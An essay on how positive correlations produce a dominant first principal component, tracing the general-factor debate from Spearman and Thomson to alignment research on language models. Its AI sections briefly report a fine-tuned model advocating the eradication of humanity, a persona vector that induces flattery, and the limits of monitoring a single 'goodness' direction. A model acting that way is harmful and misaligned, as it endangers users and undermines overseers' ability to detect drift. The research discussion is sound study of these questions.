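# Dominant first principal components and the general-factor fallacy, from intelligence tests to language models

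## Principal components, correlated scores and the question they raise

Principal component analysis is a statistical method for replacing many related measurements with a few summary numbers. The first principal component, or PC1, is the weighted sum of the measurements that keeps as much of their variation as a single number can. When the measurements all tend to rise and fall together, PC1 usually keeps a large share of that variation. This can tempt people to conclude that a single underlying cause drives all the measurements.

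Psychologists have argued over that step for more than a century, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. The same argument now arises in AI research. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared language models on tests of honesty, safety and similar behaviour, and concluded that alignment (roughly, behaving as people intend and would want) is a "unified construct" comparable to general intelligence.

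The general-factor fallacy is to infer a single underlying cause from the mere presence of a dominant first component. The conclusion may be true, but positive correlations are enough, by algebra alone, to produce a component on which every measurement counts in the same direction, and those correlations can arise in several ways. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), compares the inference to reading the time off a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon even when it is.

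### Five pupils, three tests

Take five imaginary pupils who sit three tests, each marked on its own scale.

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 55 | 12 |
| Ben | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Cara | 14 | 50 | 14 |
| Dan | 13 | 40 | 6 |
| Eve | 12 | 45 | 8 |

The *variance* of a test is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. Vocabulary has a mean of 14 and a variance of 2, while arithmetic has a mean of 50 and a variance of 50. Arithmetic looks far more variable only because its marks come in bigger steps. The usual fix is to standardise the scores by subtracting the test's mean from each one and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Every test then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

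The *correlation* between two tests is the average, over all pupils, of the product of each pupil's two standardised scores. For vocabulary and arithmetic the five products are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that the scores have a perfect rising straight-line relationship, −1 a perfect falling one, and 0 no straight-line relationship. The *correlation matrix* is the table of correlations between every pair of tests. When all or nearly all of its entries are positive, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*.

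| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Puzzles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| *Loading on PC1* | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

PC1 is a weighted sum of each pupil's standardised test scores, with the weights chosen to make the variance of the totals as large as possible. Doubling all the weights would quadruple the variance, so their size has to be limited, and by convention their squares must sum to 1. In the example the best weights are about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54. Ana has the highest total, 1.6, and Dan the lowest, −2.0.

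The variance of these totals, called the component's eigenvalue, is 2.34. The three standardised tests each have a variance of 1, so PC1 accounts for 2.34 / 3, or 78 percent, of the total variance. This ratio is the *variance explained*. A test's *loading* is its correlation with PC1, shown in the bottom row of the matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in their widely read review *Principal component analysis*, instead use "loading" for the weights themselves. Multiplying the weights by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the correlations. Jolliffe and Cadima also point out that the signs are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every weight changes nothing of substance, so neither end of a component is the "high" or "good" end until somebody names it.

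The pupils are invented, and their scores were chosen to correlate for the example. PC1 still accounts for 78 percent of the variance, even though no ability produced the scores.

### Components and factors

Principal component analysis redescribes data. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8 percent of the variance and all its loadings have the same sign, so they read it as "overall size". The second component contrasts length with height and width, which they read as an aspect of shape. Together, the two components helped them identify a group of teeth that probably came from one species. But "overall size" is a name for a weighted average of the measurements, and the analysis doesn't explain why some teeth were bigger.

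*Factor analysis* starts from the other end. It supposes that unobserved variables, the factors, help to produce the scores. With a single factor the model is

$$x_j = a_j f + e_j$$

where $x_j$ is the score on test $j$, $f$ is the factor, $a_j$ is the strength of the test's dependence on it, and $e_j$ is whatever belongs to that test alone, including noise. So a component is something an analyst computes from the tests, and a factor is something the model says the tests depend on.

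This makes the factor model a stronger claim, and data can contradict it. If one factor accounts for all the correlation, scores on any two tests should be uncorrelated among people with the same value of $f$. In a data set of ten car attributes that Shalizi uses in teaching, two principal components describe 83 percent of the variance. The first clearly reflects size, since it rises with price, weight, engine size and nearly everything else, and falls with fuel economy. Yet a model in which two factors account for all the correlations among the attributes badly fails the corresponding test. Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a model than failing it is against one, because quite different arrangements of hidden causes can produce almost the same correlations.

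Principal component analysis and factor analysis also give different percentages for the same data. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four cognitive tests from a large British health database, with absolute correlations between 0.30 and 0.405. PC1 accounted for 55 percent of the variance, and the general factor in a factor model accounted for 40 percent. PC1's share is higher because it includes some of the variance specific to each test, whereas the factor covers only the variance they share. A percentage for "the general factor" therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

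In practice, people tend to treat principal components analysis and factor analysis as interchangeable, and to interpret the results of both as causes. Shalizi's Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2008), describe a "natural impulse" to treat each factor as a real thing and each loading as the size of its effect. "Sometimes all this is even right", the notes add, but it is hard to tell when.

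### The general factor of intelligence

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children's marks in seemingly unrelated school subjects correlated positively. He proposed that each mark was the sum of a general ability, which he labelled *g*, and an ability specific to the subject. This was a proper one-factor model, and larger data sets refuted it because correlations between tests remained after accounting for *g*. Later psychologists kept *g* and added further factors beside or below it.

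A *general factor* in this broader sense is a factor on which every test in a set loads in the same direction. Researchers repeatedly find one in mental tests, where it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's performance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent, while Shalizi, a critic of *g*, puts the typical figure nearer a third.

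What *g* is remains in dispute, and the two main options are that it is reflective or formative. A *reflective* variable causes the test scores, while a *formative* variable results from them, as a decathlete's points total results from ten events. Most models of intelligence treat *g* as reflective. Yet according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, one standard way to measure *g* is to take the first principal component of a varied set of tests. That component is formative by construction. The same paper treats *g* as a universal finding but calls the cause of the covariation a mystery. Researchers can thus accept the statistic without accepting a single cause, and the fallacy is to infer the cause from the statistic.

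### Directions inside a language model

The same question arises in AI about two kinds of data. One is much like the pupils' table, with models in place of pupils and safety tests in place of school tests. The other comes from inside a single model.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. The list can be treated as coordinates, so that the model's state at that moment is a point in *activation space*, which commonly has thousands of dimensions. Most of the work described in later sections concerns the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a common working hypothesis that a concept can correspond to a direction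 in this space, and that the further a state lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The survey finds good support for the idea that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence that not all do.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to take the model's average activations while it shows some behaviour and subtract its average activations while it does not. Adding a multiple of this vector as the model writes should produce more of the behaviour, and subtracting a multiple should produce less.

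A steering vector that represents a character trait is also called a *persona vector*. In *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic built them for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). They started with a plain-language description of each trait and used prompts that drew out opposite behaviours. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model flatter the user.

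That is causal evidence, but it is limited. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention may affect several features at once, or work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use for the behaviour, and that a vector found in one setting may fail in another. A direction that can change a behaviour is therefore not necessarily what usually produces it.

A researcher who has vectors for many traits can measure how closely their directions agree and run a principal component analysis on the whole set. If PC1 puts cruelty and deceit at one end and kindness and honesty at the other, it looks like an axis of good and bad in the model's "mind". This is the same inference as with the school tests, made from vectors instead of test scores.

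### Emergent misalignment

An effect called *emergent misalignment* has made such an axis seem plausible. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and people expect it to change how the model does that task and little else. But when the researchers who named the effect fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and even advocated eradicating humanity.

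*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misbehaviour on prompts outside the training subject, the bad content must also fall outside that subject, and the change must not come from the model becoming less capable. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice does not qualify.

One explanation is that the narrow training strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, which then affects its behavior everywhere. This is a *common-cause model*, in which one unobserved variable produces the correlations among all the observed ones. Other researchers point to the intention that the training data imply, or to properties of the training process, and Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) deny in *Emergent Misalignment Is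 Not Magical* that a general misalignment direction carries over from one such model to another.

### Why the cause matters for training

Suppose a tutor drills Dan, who came last, in vocabulary until he scores 16 instead of 13. With the weights and averages held as they were, his PC1 total rises from −2.0 to −0.8, but he is no better at arithmetic. If a general ability did lie behind all three tests, and the tutor found a way to raise it, all three marks would go up. The correlation matrix is the same whether or not such an ability exists, but the effects of intervening are different.

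A developer that trains a model to be more honest faces the same question as the tutor. If honesty, caution and fairness share a cause, and the training acts on that cause, caution and fairness may improve too. If the three merely correlate across existing models, the overall score may rise while caution and fairness stay the same. That would matter most for behaviours that are hard to test or train directly, because the developer would be relying on training in other behaviours to improve them.

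*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), suggests the hopeful hypothesis that good behaviour is "organized around broader model-level traits rather than isolated task-specific responses". If so, scores on different alignment tests should correlate positively, as the paper argues, but other accounts predict the same correlation. A developer that works hard on safety probably trains against both lying and dangerous advice, using separate data for each. Its models would do well on both tests even if the two behaviours had nothing in common inside any of the models.

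The cause also matters for monitoring. Anthropic proposes watching persona vectors for signs that a model's character is drifting. If one direction governed bad behaviour in general, a developer could expect to catch most trouble by monitoring it. But if that direction only summarises a set of separate tendencies, a model could go wrong in one of them with little change along that direction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even the hopeful answer would matter little. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The book's website discusses emergent misalignment under the heading *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* and calls the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one". It acknowledges that tuning a model to act well in one respect might make it act well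 in many, which would make relatively weak AI systems more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected.

They give two reasons for not extending the hope to superintelligence. First, the "goodness" direction inside a model is probably only a correlate of real goodness (it might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus), so a very powerful system that pursued it to the limit would produce bad outcomes. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behaviour. Neither reason depends on whether the good behaviours share a cause, so someone convinced that the single axis is real could still accept both.

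## Why positive correlations produce a large first component

In the pupils' table, all three tests load positively on PC1, which accounts for 78 percent of the variance. The loadings must share a sign because all three correlations are positive. The average correlation and the number of tests almost completely determine the 78 percent.

### Loadings of one sign

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about *eigenvectors*, underlies the loadings. Oskar Perron proved it in 1907 for tables of positive numbers, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912. An eigenvector of a square table is a list of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales the list. PC1's weights are the eigenvector of the correlation matrix with the largest eigenvalue. For the pupils, the weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54. Multiplying them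 by the vocabulary row of the matrix (1, 0.8, 0.6) and adding the products gives 1.40, which is 2.34 times the vocabulary weight of 0.60. The other two rows give the same factor, apart from rounding.

According to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a correlation matrix whose entries are all positive has a single largest eigenvalue, and the weights in the corresponding eigenvector all have the same sign. Every other eigenvector has weights of both signs. PC1 is therefore a weighted total of the variables, and each later component contrasts some variables with others.

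The reason is short. The variance of a weighted sum of standardised scores is

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on variable $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between variables $i$ and $j$. Suppose somebody proposes weights of mixed sign. Replace each negative weight with its absolute value. The squares still sum to 1, as the convention requires. Terms in which the two weights already agreed in sign stay as they were, and terms in which they disagreed turn from negative to positive, because $r_{ij}$ is positive. The variance has gone up, so the mixed weights were not the best ones. A weight of zero can't be best either, since a test that correlates with all the others adds more variance than it costs when it gets a little weight.

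This argument holds whatever produced the correlations. Switching from principal components to factor analysis doesn't avoid this result, because Krijnen (2004) proved that positive covariances (unstandardised correlations) also force positive loadings in the one-factor model and in hierarchical models that place a general factor above several narrower ones.

The theorem still holds if some correlations are zero, provided a chain of positive correlations links every variable to every other. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), which gives this version, also warns against confusing a positive matrix with a positive definite one. A correlation matrix is positive definite if every weighted sum of the variables has a variance above zero, and nearly all of them are. Perron's condition is that every entry is positive, which many correlation matrices don't meet.

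Positive loadings on PC1 don't imply that every correlation is positive. Suppose A correlates at 0.5 with both B and C, while B and C correlate at −0.1. All three variables load positively on PC1, which accounts for 55 percent of the variance.

### A floor under the first eigenvalue

PC1 uses the best possible weights, so its variance is at least as large as that of any other weighting. Equal weights are the easiest to try. With $n$ variables, each weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the variance of the sum is the total of all entries in the correlation matrix divided by $n$. The $n$ diagonal entries are 1, and the other $n(n-1)$ entries average $\bar r$, the mean correlation. So

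$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\big(n + n(n-1)\bar r\big) \;=\; 1 + (n-1)\bar r$$

where $\lambda_1$ is PC1's eigenvalue. Dividing by $n$ turns this into a floor on the variance explained, $\bar r + (1-\bar r)/n$, which is never below the mean correlation itself. The bound holds for every correlation matrix, including those with negative entries. Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021), in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*, prove it and trace it to earlier work by Nicewander and Meyer.

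When all the correlations equal some positive $r$, PC1's eigenvalue equals the floor, and each of the other components has an eigenvalue of $1-r$. PC1's eigenvalue also equals the floor whenever all the rows of a positive correlation matrix have the same total, because the largest eigenvalue of a positive matrix lies between the smallest and largest row totals. The pupils' rows add up to 2.4, 2.4 and 2.2. Their mean correlation is 0.667, which puts the floor at 2.333, and the actual eigenvalue is 2.338. The mean correlation and the number of tests alone would have given the correct 78 percent.

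| Variables | Every correlation | PC1 | Each other component | Each component if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 24% | 4% | 5% |

Five uncorrelated variables give each component 20 percent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair raises the first component's (PC1's) share to 36 percent. With twenty variables at the same correlation, PC1's share is only 24 percent, but PC1 is six times the size of the next component, up from about twice. "Large" can thus mean a large share or a large lead, and adding variables at the same correlation lowers the share while increasing the lead. Percentages from a battery of five tests and a battery of twenty therefore aren't comparable without allowing for the number of tests.

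Weak correlations can produce a large first component if they run through hundreds of variables. Stepanov and colleagues work through an extreme case, a matrix of 406 variables with a mean correlation of only 0.14. The first eigenvalue must be at least 57.7, which is 14 percent of the variance. If it were exactly 57.7, the other 405 eigenvalues would average about 0.86, so PC1 is at least 67 times as large as the average of the other components.

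The formula also fits the UK Biobank figures. If all correlations equal $r$, a one-factor model explains a fraction $r$ of the variance, while PC1 explains $r + (1-r)/n$. Four tests that all correlated at 0.4, near the top of the reported range, would give 40 percent for the factor and 55 percent for PC1, the same percentages as in the real data.

When the correlations are fairly even, PC1 is also close to the plain average of the standardised scores. In the 406-variable case, Stepanov and colleagues show that the cosine between PC1's weights and equal weights is at least 0.985. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) uses row totals to explain the same pattern in the internal representations of language models. The covariances there are positive and fairly uniform, so the first component points almost exactly along the average. In such data, finding that PC1 "measures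 overall performance" adds little, because PC1 is nearly the overall average.

### Two causes behind one large component

Suppose three verbal and three spatial tests correlate at 0.7 within each kind and 0.2 between kinds, and that two completely independent abilities, $V$ and $S$, produce these correlations. Each verbal test is $0.83V + 0.12S$ plus its own noise, and each spatial test is $0.12V + 0.83S$ plus its own noise. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at $0.83^2 + 0.12^2$, about 0.7, and two tests of different kinds at $2 \times 0.83 \times 0.12$, about 0.2.

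Every row of the matrix sums to 1 + 2(0.7) + 3(0.2) = 3. The first eigenvalue is therefore 3, out of a total of 6, so PC1 explains 50 percent of the variance, and all six tests load on it at 0.71. PC2 weights the verbal tests positively and the spatial tests negatively. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 2(0.7) − 3(0.2) = 1.8, so it explains 30 percent. The other four components explain 5 percent each and reflect differences between tests of the same kind.

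There is no general ability in this example. PC1 is in effect the sum of $V$ and $S$, and tutoring that raised $V$ would improve verbal scores a lot and spatial scores very little. The pattern doesn't depend on having only two causes, and Shalizi gets a similar result with thousands of independent abilities.

Six tests that all correlated at 0.4 would also give PC1 exactly 50 percent, with equal loadings, because their mean correlation is the same. But PC2 would explain 10 percent of the variance instead of 30, so an analyst who reports only PC1's share leaves out the number that distinguishes the two cases.

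Even the full correlation matrix isn't enough to determine whether a general ability exists. The same correlations follow exactly from a model in which a general ability accounts for 20 percent of the variance of every test, and separate verbal and spatial abilities account for another 50 percent of the variance of their own tests. In that model, PC1's 50 percent greatly overstates the general ability's share, because PC1 also captures variance from verbal and spatial ability.

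If the correlation between verbal and spatial tests falls from 0.2 to 0.01, PC1 explains 40.5 percent of the variance and PC2 explains 39.5 percent. The theorem still applies, so all six loadings on PC1 are positive even though it explains barely more than PC2. At a correlation of exactly zero, each component explains 40 percent, and any mixture of the verbal total and the spatial total explains the same share. According to the Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, software returns an essentially arbitrary choice when components tie.

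### What random correlations give

When all the correlations are positive, a theorem guarantees that the first component's loadings share one sign, but not that this component explains much more variance than the others. Shalizi makes this distinction in *g, a Statistical Myth*, adding that the largest factor typically does explain a large share of the variance if there aren't too many variables and the correlations aren't too weak.

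To find out how typical this was, Shalizi drew the ten correlations among five simulated tests at random between 0 and 1, discarding any correlation matrix that was not positive definite. Shalizi then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary subjects and fitted a single factor. The simulation was repeated a thousand times, and Shalizi also tried several variations.

| Variables | Range of the random correlations | Mean share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
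|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 47.1% | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 43.2% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 28.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | −1 to 1 | 40.0% | 7.0 |
| 5 | −1 to 0 | 29.4% | 2.9 |

These percentages come from factor analysis, and PC1's would be higher. In the first random table, for example, the factor explained 55.9 percent of the variance, while PC1 explains about 59.5 percent. The 28.9 percent for correlations between 0 and 0.5 is roughly what we would expect from the algebra, because a single factor explains a share of the variance close to the mean correlation, and such correlations average 0.25 before the program discards any tables.

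That first random table also shows that a factor can "explain" a high percentage of the variance, here more than half, even when a one-factor model is false. Under such a model, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For tests 1 and 5 the product is 0.52, but the actual correlation is 0.24. The formal test overwhelmingly rejected the model, as it should have, because the correlations were random numbers.

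Shalizi then dropped test 2, as a test designer might, because its loading of only 0.28 made it look like a poor measure of the factor. The other loadings barely changed, and the factor's share of the variance rose from 55.9 to 67.9 percent. Designers who keep the tests that correlate best with the rest will raise the mean correlation, and with it the first component's share of the variance, whatever the tests measure.

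The simulations suggest that a first component with a 40 or 50 percent share of the variance is ordinary for a handful of positively correlated tests. They do not model real intelligence tests, which are not random numbers and usually come in batteries of more than six. Tal Yarkoni's blog post *what the general factor of intelligence is and isn't* similarly argues that a strong first factor means that many of the variables correlate positively, which anyone who had looked at the correlation matrix already knew.

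### Cronbach's alpha

Psychologists also report Cronbach's alpha for almost every test, as an index of *internal consistency*, meaning how strongly the test's items are related to one another. In *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, Sijtsma (2009) objects that researchers persistently take a high alpha as evidence that the items "measure the same thing", when alpha is unrelated to the internal structure of the test.

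For standardised variables the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

Standardized alpha depends only on the number of variables and their mean correlation, and the denominator of its formula is a lower bound on PC1's eigenvalue. Alpha is 0.83 for five variables that correlate at 0.5 and also for twenty that correlate at 0.2, although PC1 explains 60 percent of the variance in the first case and 24 percent in the second. When a paper reports a mean correlation of 0.5 among five measures, a first component of 60 percent and an alpha of 0.83, all three figures reflect the same finding.

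Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, compares two four-item tests. In one, every correlation is 0.3. In the other, the items form two pairs, with correlations of 0.7 within pairs and 0.1 between them. The mean correlation is 0.3 in both tests, so alpha is 0.63 for both. PC1 also explains the same share of the variance in both, 47.5 percent. The tests differ in PC2, which explains 17.5 percent of the variance in the first and 37.5 percent in the second. They also differ in the spread of their correlations, which Cortina recommends checking.

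A test with enough items can have a high alpha even when the items don't share a single factor. Researchers commonly treat an alpha above 0.70 as adequate. Cortina calculates that eighteen items split into two uncorrelated groups reach 0.90 if the items within each group correlate at 0.7. Cortina also describes a 1977 simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik in which ten items, each drawing on two of five independent factors, had an alpha of 0.81.

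Sijtsma describes a questionnaire that asked 828 residents near a foul-smelling factory how they coped with the smell. Alpha for the eight items was 0.78, and the first component had an eigenvalue of 3.2, or 40 percent of the variance. Only one other eigenvalue exceeded 1, at 1.1. Even so, the items fell into two sets of four, each loading mainly on a different factor.

The manual for the statistics package Stata illustrates its alpha command with eight "somewhat arbitrarily chosen" facts about cars, including price, headroom, weight and turning circle. After the software reverses the sign of one variable, the mean correlation is 0.525 and alpha is 0.90, a value that would satisfy most designers of personality questionnaires. By the floor formula, PC1 explains at least 58 percent of the variance.

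### Reversing a score

The variable was the car's repair record, and Stata reversed its scoring because its correlations with the others were mostly negative. This reversal, called *sign reflection*, multiplies a standardised variable by −1, which flips the sign of all its correlations and changes nothing else. Researchers routinely do this without comment, for instance when they score correct answers instead of errors, or speed instead of time taken.

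Suppose the puzzles had been scored by number of mistakes. The correlations of puzzles with vocabulary and arithmetic would be −0.6 instead of 0.6, and the positive manifold would be gone. PC1 would have weights of 0.60, 0.60 and −0.54 and would look like a contrast between schoolwork and puzzles. Its eigenvalue would still be 2.34 and its share of the variance would still be 78 percent, because reversing a variable's sign does not change any eigenvalue. In the car data that Shalizi uses in teaching, reversing fuel economy alone would make all ten loadings on the size component positive.

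Reversing the puzzles score affects the mean correlation much more, lowering it from 0.67 to −0.13, and lowers alpha from 0.86 to −0.55. Sijtsma notes that negative alphas occur in practice when a researcher accidentally codes positively and negatively worded questions in the same direction. The lower bound on the largest eigenvalue, $1 + (n-1)\bar r$, drops to 0.73, which is still valid but uninformative, since the largest eigenvalue is never below 1.

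Stepanov and colleagues derive a floor that avoids the problem by using squared correlations, which have no sign. The eigenvalues add up to $n$, and their squares add up to the total of all the squared entries in the matrix. The sum of their squares can't exceed the largest eigenvalue times their sum. So

$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; 1 + (n-1)\,\overline{r^2}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean of the squared correlations. For the pupils this gives 1.91, or 64 percent, whichever way anybody scores the puzzles. It also explains why Shalizi's random correlations between −1 and 1 still produced a factor with 40 percent of the variance. Strong correlations of any sign make a large first component.

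The same choice arises with language models. A researcher can score how often a model lies or how often it tells the truth, and the sign of the cosine between two steering vectors depends on which behaviour the researcher subtracts from which. Scoring every behaviour so that "good" is high is reasonable, but it also determines what the signs of the correlations mean.

Reflection, or reversing the scoring of variables, cannot turn every set of correlations into a positive manifold. Reversing one of three variables flips the signs of two of their three correlations, so the product of the three correlations keeps its sign. If three variables all correlate negatively with one another, that product is negative, and no rescoring can make all three correlations positive. If no correlation is zero, rescoring can produce a positive manifold exactly when this product is positive for every set of three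 variables. Five variables have 1,024 possible sign patterns, and reversing scores can make only 16 of them all positive. A positive manifold is therefore a fact about the data, even when the researcher chose the scoring afterwards, and finding one would be surprising if the signs were random.

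## Sampling models: many independent causes that look like one factor

Charles Spearman attributed the positive manifold to a single general ability. He inferred this ability from a finer pattern in the correlations, not from the size of a first component. A general ability would produce that pattern, and he thought nothing else was likely to.

### Spearman's tetrads

Psychologists call Spearman's 1904 theory the *two-factor theory*. In this theory, a pupil's standardised mark on test $i$ is $a_i g + s_i$, where $a_i$ is the test's loading on *g* and $s_i$ is the specific part, including noise. As in any one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = a_i a_j$.

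With four tests, $r_{12}r_{34}$ and $r_{13}r_{24}$ must be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. So

$$r_{12}r_{34} - r_{13}r_{24} = 0$$

This quantity is a *tetrad difference*. The theory requires every tetrad difference in a battery to be zero, apart from sampling error. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the two products are 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48, which both equal 0.3024.

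Tetrad differences can reveal a second cause that is not apparent from PC1's share of the variance. In the earlier example with two independent abilities, tests of the same kind correlated at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.2, yet PC1 still explained 50 percent of the variance. For two verbal and two spatial tests from that battery, one tetrad difference is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is far from zero.

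The tetrads nearly vanished in Spearman's small early batteries, but not in the larger ones that refuted his theory. He came to accept *group factors*, which run through some of the tests but not all. Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, complains that later psychologists rescued *g* by redefining it as the first principal component. Every data set has a first principal component, so no data could refute the redefined claim.

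### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already questioned whether Spearman's pattern would establish a general factor, even if the correlations showed it. Spearman had concluded that group factors alone would give a patchwork of high and low correlations instead. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) pointed out that this conclusion assumes the groups don't overlap.

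Thomson used dice to keep psychology out of the argument. Each "test" was a set of dice, and its score was their total. If two tests have $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and share $l$ of them, their expected correlation is $l/\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$. One test had 20 dice and another had 21, with 5 in common, so their expected correlation was 0.24.

Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten, so the design contained nothing close to a general factor. Thomson then compared this design with a second one in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects even to begin to tell the two designs apart.

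Thomson and some students also threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied the criterion Spearman used at the time. If one factor produces the correlations, the columns of the correlation table are proportional to one another, which is the tetrad condition in another form. The correlation between columns should then be 1 after a correction for sampling error. The dice averaged 1.04 on the ordinary version of the criterion and 1.01 on a stricter one, since the correction can push the figure slightly above 1. Anyone who didn't know that the scores came from dice would have counted them as evidence for general ability.

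Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman compared the experiment to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson answered that the arrangement was part of the stated conditions and met the criterion regardless. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since its existence was still "an entirely open question". This seems right to me, but a contrived arrangement doesn't show whether such overlaps are at all likely.

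Thomson's later work dealt with that by leaving the overlaps to chance. *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919) treated the matter as a general problem in probability, and *The General Factor Fallacy in Psychology* followed in 1920. Thomson came to call the result the sampling theory of ability.

### Drawing bonds at random

Suppose the mind contains $N$ independent elementary abilities with equal variance, which Thomson called *bonds*. Test $i$ draws on each bond with probability $p_i$, independently of the other tests, and a person's score is the sum of their values on the bonds drawn.

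Test $i$ uses about $p_i N$ bonds. Variances of independent quantities add, so the test's variance is $p_i N$ times the variance of one bond. Tests $i$ and $j$ have about $p_i p_j N$ bonds in common, and those bonds are the only reason for the two scores to move together, so the covariance is $p_i p_j N$ times the variance of one bond. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

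$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N}\,\sqrt{p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

A single factor with loadings $\sqrt{p_i}$ and $\sqrt{p_j}$ would give exactly the same correlation. The tetrad differences also vanish, because both products in each one equal $\sqrt{p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4}$.

Take 1,000 bonds and three tests that use fractions of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49.

| Tests | Bonds used | Expected bonds in common | Correlation | Product of one-factor loadings |
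|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 810 and 640 | 518 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 810 and 490 | 397 | 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 640 and 490 | 314 | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |

These are expected values, and any particular draw will stray from them a little. The straying shrinks as the number of bonds grows.

The "factor" in this model is the sum of a person's 1,000 bonds. The correlation between test $i$ and this sum is $\sqrt{p_i}$, which is the test's loading, and among people with the same sum the tests are, in expectation, uncorrelated. The sum therefore behaves statistically just as *g* should, even though nothing in the model pushes the bonds up or down together.

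The two models predict different effects from an intervention. A tutor who strengthened every bond behind test 3 would also strengthen about 49 percent of the bonds behind each of the other two tests, so those scores would rise somewhat too. Strengthening only the bonds that test 1 uses and test 3 doesn't would raise the score on test 1 but not on test 3. In Spearman's theory, changing *g* affects every score, while changing a specific ability affects only one.

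### 2,766 abilities and one factor

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi ran a variant of Thomson's model with 11 tests, the number in the revised Wechsler adult intelligence scale. Shalizi drew two random numbers between 1 and 500 for each test. The first determined how many abilities the test used from a shared pool of 500, and the second determined how many abilities only that test used. The model had 2,766 abilities in all. Only 3 were used in every test, and every test used at least 232.

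Shalizi then gave 1,000 simulated people independent, normally distributed values for every ability. He calculated each test score by adding up the relevant abilities and a little measurement noise. A single factor described 47.8% of the variance in the scores.

The derivation above extends to tests that also draw on abilities no other test uses. If test $i$ draws on $s_i$ abilities from the shared pool and $k_i$ that are unique to it, its expected loading is $s_i/\sqrt{500(s_i+k_i)}$. The table compares these expected loadings with those from the factor analysis.

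| Test | From the pool | Its own | Loading by the formula | Loading found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 28 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 326 | 62 | 0.740 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 313 | 45 | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| 4 | 154 | 78 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 229 | 473 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| 6 | 405 | 26 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| 7 | 266 | 195 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 278 | 473 | 0.454 | 0.431 |
| 9 | 479 | 403 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 462 | 150 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
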